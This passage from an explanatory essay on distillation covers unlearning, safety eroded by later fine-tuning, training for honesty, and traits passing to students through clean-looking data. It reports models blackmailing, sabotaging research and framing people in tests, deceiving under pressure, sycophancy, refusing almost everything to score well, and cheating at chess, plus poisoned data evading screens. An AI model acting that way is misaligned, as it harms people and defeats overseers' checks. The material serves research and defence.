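- The student must start from random or heavily damaged parameters, because an existing model trained to match the same outputs keeps its old abilities within easy reach.
- The teacher must have suppressed the ability well. In an experiment on forgetting multiplication and division, one unlearning method left the teacher with 1.3% accuracy on them and another left 6.8%. The second teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.
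- Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to a copy of the teacher's parameters and repairing the copy by distillation. More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant as one retrained without the unwanted data, for 60–80% of the computation.
- The student may lose other abilities. When the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, its score on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. They think longer distillation would have reduced this loss.

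Even then, the student is only slower to relearn. Someone with enough Korean text can teach Korean to any model.

### Safe behaviour that later training wears away

A model that behaves well may be easy to change, which is a problem for developers who want good behaviour to last. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting harmful web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. The student was an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on grade-school mathematics.

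| Model | Complied before fine-tuning | Complied after |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student's base model with ordinary safety training and no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student trained on text the teacher wrote | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student trained on its own text, guided by the teacher's probabilities | 0.16% | 5.16% |

All four models had also trained on the same ordinary safety data. Before the mathematics training, the two students looked about as safe as their teacher. Afterwards, the one that had learned from the teacher's writing was no safer than a model without a teacher. Shang and colleagues think this is because text written by a safe teacher rarely contains the harmful passages the student would produce, so the student never learns to correct them. The more successful student also scored much higher than its teacher on general tests, averaging 48% against 27%.

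The protection was only partial. A larger student, Llama-3-8B, complied with 11.86% of harmful requests after training on mathematics, compared with 16.66% for the same model without the teacher. When harmful examples made up at least 20% of the later training data, the 1.7-billion-parameter student was no safer than the model without a teacher, while the teacher remained much safer than both.

Distillation can also weaken safety that the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that three students complied with harmful requests more often on most tests after distillation, although they had learned from harmless instructions. On one test, one student's compliance rate rose by 35 percentage points. A developer who distils a model for a purpose unrelated to safety therefore has to repeat the safety tests,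 and perhaps the safety training.

### Teaching honesty and good conduct

Fairness shows in a model's answers, so the teacher's labels can pass some of it on. What a model has memorised depends largely on its own training data, and how easily it changes depends on its own parameters, so developers have to address both in the student itself. Honesty and good conduct also show in answers, but they are harder to classify because nobody can test every situation in which a model might lie or cause harm.

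In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which training texts improve how a model behaves in situations the texts don't describe. Their tests at Anthropic put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. They then fine-tuned it on various texts.

| Training text | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
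|---|---|---|
| An AI resisting temptations much like those in the test | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of text, written under instructions to weigh the ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of that text | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of the model's conduct. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training, which the blackmail test alone would not have revealed.

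A model wrote all of this training text. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the advice, so student and teacher were the same model, except that the teacher had extra instructions. In the last step, the teacher rewrote each answer with the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) in its prompt. Without this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training. Testing the chain version of the transmission view requires this kind of experiment, and here most of the gain came from the constitution and the extra work of applying it.

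Other model-written texts helped without showing the model what to do in the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why such documents work better than chats with the same content. A student's earlier training also affects what it learns from examples. In a related experiment published by Anthropic, two models received identical fine-tuning but adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents describing different intended behaviour.

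A model can also become more honest without a better teacher. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. One was deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. The best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, 39% on concealing uncertainty and 26% on sycophancy, which is agreeing with users who are wrong. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen.

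The rules barred the agents from using training text written by themselves or by any larger model. In 74% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, some of the training data came from the model they were trying to improve. Most methods also used templates and public datasets. One of those datasets, UltraChat, consists of conversations generated by ChatGPT, so the ban didn't keep out all text from larger models.

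For sycophancy, the best method adjusted the model's internal activations to make it less likely to agree, then trained the unadjusted model to match the adjusted one. The adjusted copy was a better teacher than the original, although it had learned nothing new. When the agents could only fine-tune on example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap.

High scores on a single test were again misleading. The agents optimised one method on a test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second test of the same failure, and it made the model worse on a third. In experiments on harmful requests, some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. Chen and colleagues used several tests for each failure in their main experiments to reduce this problem. They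 didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Shang and colleagues' student models became less safe after one pass through a set of mathematics problems.

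## Traits and errors that pass through data that looks clean

Developers often screen training data by searching it for unwanted content, but a student can also learn traits that the text does not appear to express. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the model on the lists. The second copy also began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

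### Learning to like cats from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 experiments on the effect. Their basic design follows the original:

1. The teacher is a chatbot whose system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) says that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It receives short lists of numbers and continues them.
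2. A program discards every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, until 10,000 acceptable answers remain.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, trains on these answers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned a cat from 9.5% to 39%. With other teachers, the figure for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, for eagles from 4.7% to 71.9%, and for owls from 1.3% to 21.4%. These results come from the best of several training settings for each animal, so a typical result is weaker. A teacher with a preference for dolphins had no effect on its students, and another model, Llama 3.1, barely showed the effect.

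Training on thousands of number lists might change a model's preferences regardless of which model generated them. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested for this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) by also training control students on numbers from a model with no added preference. The controls got worse at ordinary language, as the other students did, but didn't acquire the preference.

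Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, so the numbers don't seem to contain a message about owls that any reader could decode.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same parameters. Roughly, if the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, a small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, also moves the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's were altered.

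A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's liking for owls is a, the way it writes numbers depends on a + b, and both parameters start at 0. Someone makes a teacher by raising a to 2, which also changes its number-writing from 0 to 2. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number-writing. Since a and b affect the numbers equally, training raises them equally and stops when both are 1. The student then writes numbers exactly as the teacher does and has half of the teacher's liking for owls.

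In a model built differently, the numbers it writes might depend on b − a. Matching the teacher's numbers would then raise b to 1 and lower a to −1, reducing the student's preference for owls.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, where teacher and student have identical parameters and only their instructions differ. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fairly constant direction, known as a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the preference. Instructions to love raccoons or frogs produced no useful shift, and those preferences didn't pass to the students.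 Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why the effect is weak or absent between them.

Other experiments suggest that the links between numbers and animals are arbitrary and specific to each model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the parameters shared by teacher and student made the effect stronger. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained models on random numbers but excluded selected numbers from the training loss, which changed the models' stated favourite animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. A filter therefore can't rely on a general list of suspicious numbers.

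### An artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune models with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes a model's original parameters and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices. The rank is the width of those matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 16,000 numbers, compared with a million for correcting every entry separately.

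In their experiments, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and disappeared at high ranks. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, no preference passed to the student. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard prompt chose wolves 50.4% of the time under that prompt, but only 12.9% with an empty prompt and 19.9% with one that called it ChatGPT. When the researchers applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

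However, Nief and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, and generally 10,000 examples. The best learning rate can depend on the rank, and a method that adjusts more parameters may need more data, so a failure under those settings doesn't show that the method can't transmit a preference.

Tang and colleagues have since found transmission with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small model. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but this result doesn't show how strong it would be in a fully fine-tuned large chatbot. They also found that preferences can pass between models with different starting parameters. The table gives the share of students that chose the target animal more readily than every control student, and the median increase among those students.

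| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

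This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough to move a student towards its teacher, not that it is required. It does mean that using a different base model reduces the risk without removing it. The larger increases between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's language, so increases in practice may be smaller.

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written numbers, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of the reason may be that a teacher with this preference gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions bears, which a developer who filters only the text would miss. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and then excluded animal names, much less of the preference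 passed on. Almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the larger Pythia.

Preferences for animals are harmless, but other traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. When a student from the same base model was trained on those answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the base model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%. When training was restricted to one part of the network, the student reached 59.8%. In another experiment, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, with the teacher's probabilities as labels, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

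The letter-counting skill didn't pass to a model from another developer, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. All of these experiments used LoRA, so they don't contradict Nief and colleagues, but they show that a student can gain accuracy on a subject absent from its training data. The student's answers are ultimately based on the labelled counting examples that trained the teacher, and nobody could discover this from the student's training data.

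If Nief and colleagues are right about large models, developers could avoid the effect by paying for full fine-tuning. It would remain a concern for the many people who use LoRA, including customers of commercial fine-tuning services. It would also be easy to miss because it depends on the prompt. The student that chose cats 39% of the time under Qwen's standard prompt chose them only 1% of the time under the ChatGPT prompt, so someone who tested it only with the ChatGPT prompt would have found nothing unusual. Nobody knows how often this happens in commercial distillation, and Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it does.

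### Style without accuracy

A teacher's style passes to the student much more visibly, and it can make the student look better informed than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. About 70 paid raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

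On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. More training data made the model sound more like ChatGPT without making it more accurate. When ChatGPT used a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone to be authoritative in 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of the imitation model's.

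The raters mostly weren't experts and had little time to check facts. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs, so using a model as the judge wouldn't have exposed the problem. But the students also copied a useful habit from ChatGPT. They learned to decline requests, which is partly why they produced less toxic text.

Gudibande and colleagues called imitation a false promise, but it worked better in one of their own experiments. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. Imitation failed when the student had to get knowledge it lacked from a modest number of general conversations.

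Gudibande and colleagues expected a model's abilities to roughly limit those of its imitators, but students in weak-to-strong training have since surpassed their teachers. Imitation can therefore make a student more accurate, especially when the data covers the task and the student already has much of the knowledge it needs, but a confident tone is not evidence that the student has improved.

### How an error gets laundered

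An error is laundered when the student makes it because its teacher did, and the user can see no sign of this connection and therefore trusts the answer more than the teacher's word alone would justify. Whether an error is laundered depends on the user as well as the model, because someone who knows the training history can recognise the same answer as a repetition of the teacher's.

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions about when bridges opened. It is right 70% of the time and correctly reports 70% confidence in each answer. Three steps can turn its mistakes into laundered errors.

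Hard labels record only the teacher's top answers and discard its uncertainty. A student that learns to reproduce them may give the same answers with 99% confidence, even though only 70% of them are right.

Nothing in the student's answer then shows that it came from this teacher, and the developer may not have published the training data.

Finally, the user counts the same opinion twice. Suppose the user starts with no view either way, asks both models a yes-or-no question about a bridge, and hears "yes" from both. If each model is right 70% of the time and the user takes their errors to be independent, the odds in favour of "yes" are (7/3) × (7/3), or 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84%. But if the student just repeats the teacher, its agreement adds no evidence and the probability is still 70%. Over 1,000 such questions, the user would expect about 155 mistakes and get about 300.

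Adding students strengthens the illusion. Agreement among five independent models would justify more than 98% confidence, but agreement among a teacher and four students that copy it justifies only 70%. Taking a student's stated confidence at face value is even worse, because combining its 99% with the teacher's 70% gives 99.6%.

Real students usually copy only some of their teacher's answers. Suppose this one copies half of them, chosen at random, and answers the rest independently with 70% accuracy. The two models then agree on 79% of questions and are both right on 59.5%. An answer they agree on is therefore right about 75% of the time, so their agreement is some evidence, but much less than the user supposed.

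### When losing a doubt helps

Bradley, the hearer in the Persistent Believer case, was better off without the neurosurgeon's warning only because the warning was false.

A teacher's warnings are useful only if the answers it marks as doubtful are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose it marks 200 of 1,000 answers. If the marked answers are right 40% of the time and the others 95%, then 120 of the teacher's 160 mistakes carry a warning. A student trained on the answers without the marks may repeat all 160 mistakes without warning. But if marked and unmarked answers are both right 84% of the time, the marks are useless. A user who discarded the marked answers would lose 168 correct ones, and would be better off with a student that had dropped the marks.

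Overall accuracy is 84% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to keep the marks. The developer has to check some marked and unmarked answers against the truth. Until then, keeping the marks is safer, since the developer can delete them later but a user can't recover deleted marks from the student.

### What a clean screen leaves open

Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A screen is weak evidence partly because the effect of data depends on what else the student learns from. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that some harmful examples had little effect on small models by themselves but more once harmless examples were added. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under a particular prompt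 rose from 7% to 16%. A developer who approved each dataset separately could miss this effect.

Checking the teacher's outputs for wrong answers doesn't help here either, because a list of numbers can be a valid answer to the request and still pass a trait to the student.

### Records of origin

A record of origin would list the base model a student started from, the teachers that supplied its data, and the instructions and checks the developer used. In the bridge example, the user would then know to put 70% confidence in the shared answer instead of 84%. The record wouldn't identify wrong answers, but it would keep users from treating a repeated answer as confirmation.

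A useful record would name the teacher and describe how it was trained. Tang and colleagues compared teachers that had learned to favour bears from documents stating the preference either at the beginning or at the end. Both kinds of teacher favoured bears about equally, but those trained on documents with the preference at the end passed on substantially more of it. Even a careful developer can't record everything, since pretraining data may include unlabelled text by unknown models.

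Developers who keep the training data can investigate it later. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write a given dataset. In theory, this is the instruction the teacher actually received. On number lists written by teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven existing methods never did, and an eighth did in 7 of 20. The new method sometimes named the trait even when students trained on the data hadn't acquired it, so it could give an early warning.

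This method worked less reliably when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by adjusting activations instead of writing an instruction. Skills may be even harder to detect this way. The best instruction that Dubiński and colleagues tried raised letter-counting accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%, far below what the student learned from its teacher's unrelated answers. So a search for a revealing instruction might find nothing in that data.

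### A different teacher, and different tests

Using a teacher with a different base model offers some protection, as the failed transfer of letter counting suggests. But *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking text transferred positive sentiment between model families, on subjects including New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan. Text can carry associations that number lists can't, and a different model may pick them up. A student with a different base model can still learn plainly wrong answers in the data. The two models' mistakes also won't be independent, since leading models from different developers share many of them.

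A developer can also test the student on subjects that its training data never mentions. The results of Nief and colleagues suggest running these tests with the system prompts the student will have in use, including the one from its training. Testing only for the teacher's known trait is risky, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving students often answered "wolverine".

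Adding a control student makes such tests more informative, as the letter-counting experiment shows. Its control was trained on the same requests with the same settings, but with answers from the unaltered base model. Comparing the two students revealed a change that nobody could have found by reading the data. The comparison requires a second training run and reveals only changes in behaviour that someone thinks to test. It also can't expose a mistake that the base model makes too, because both students will give the same wrong answer.
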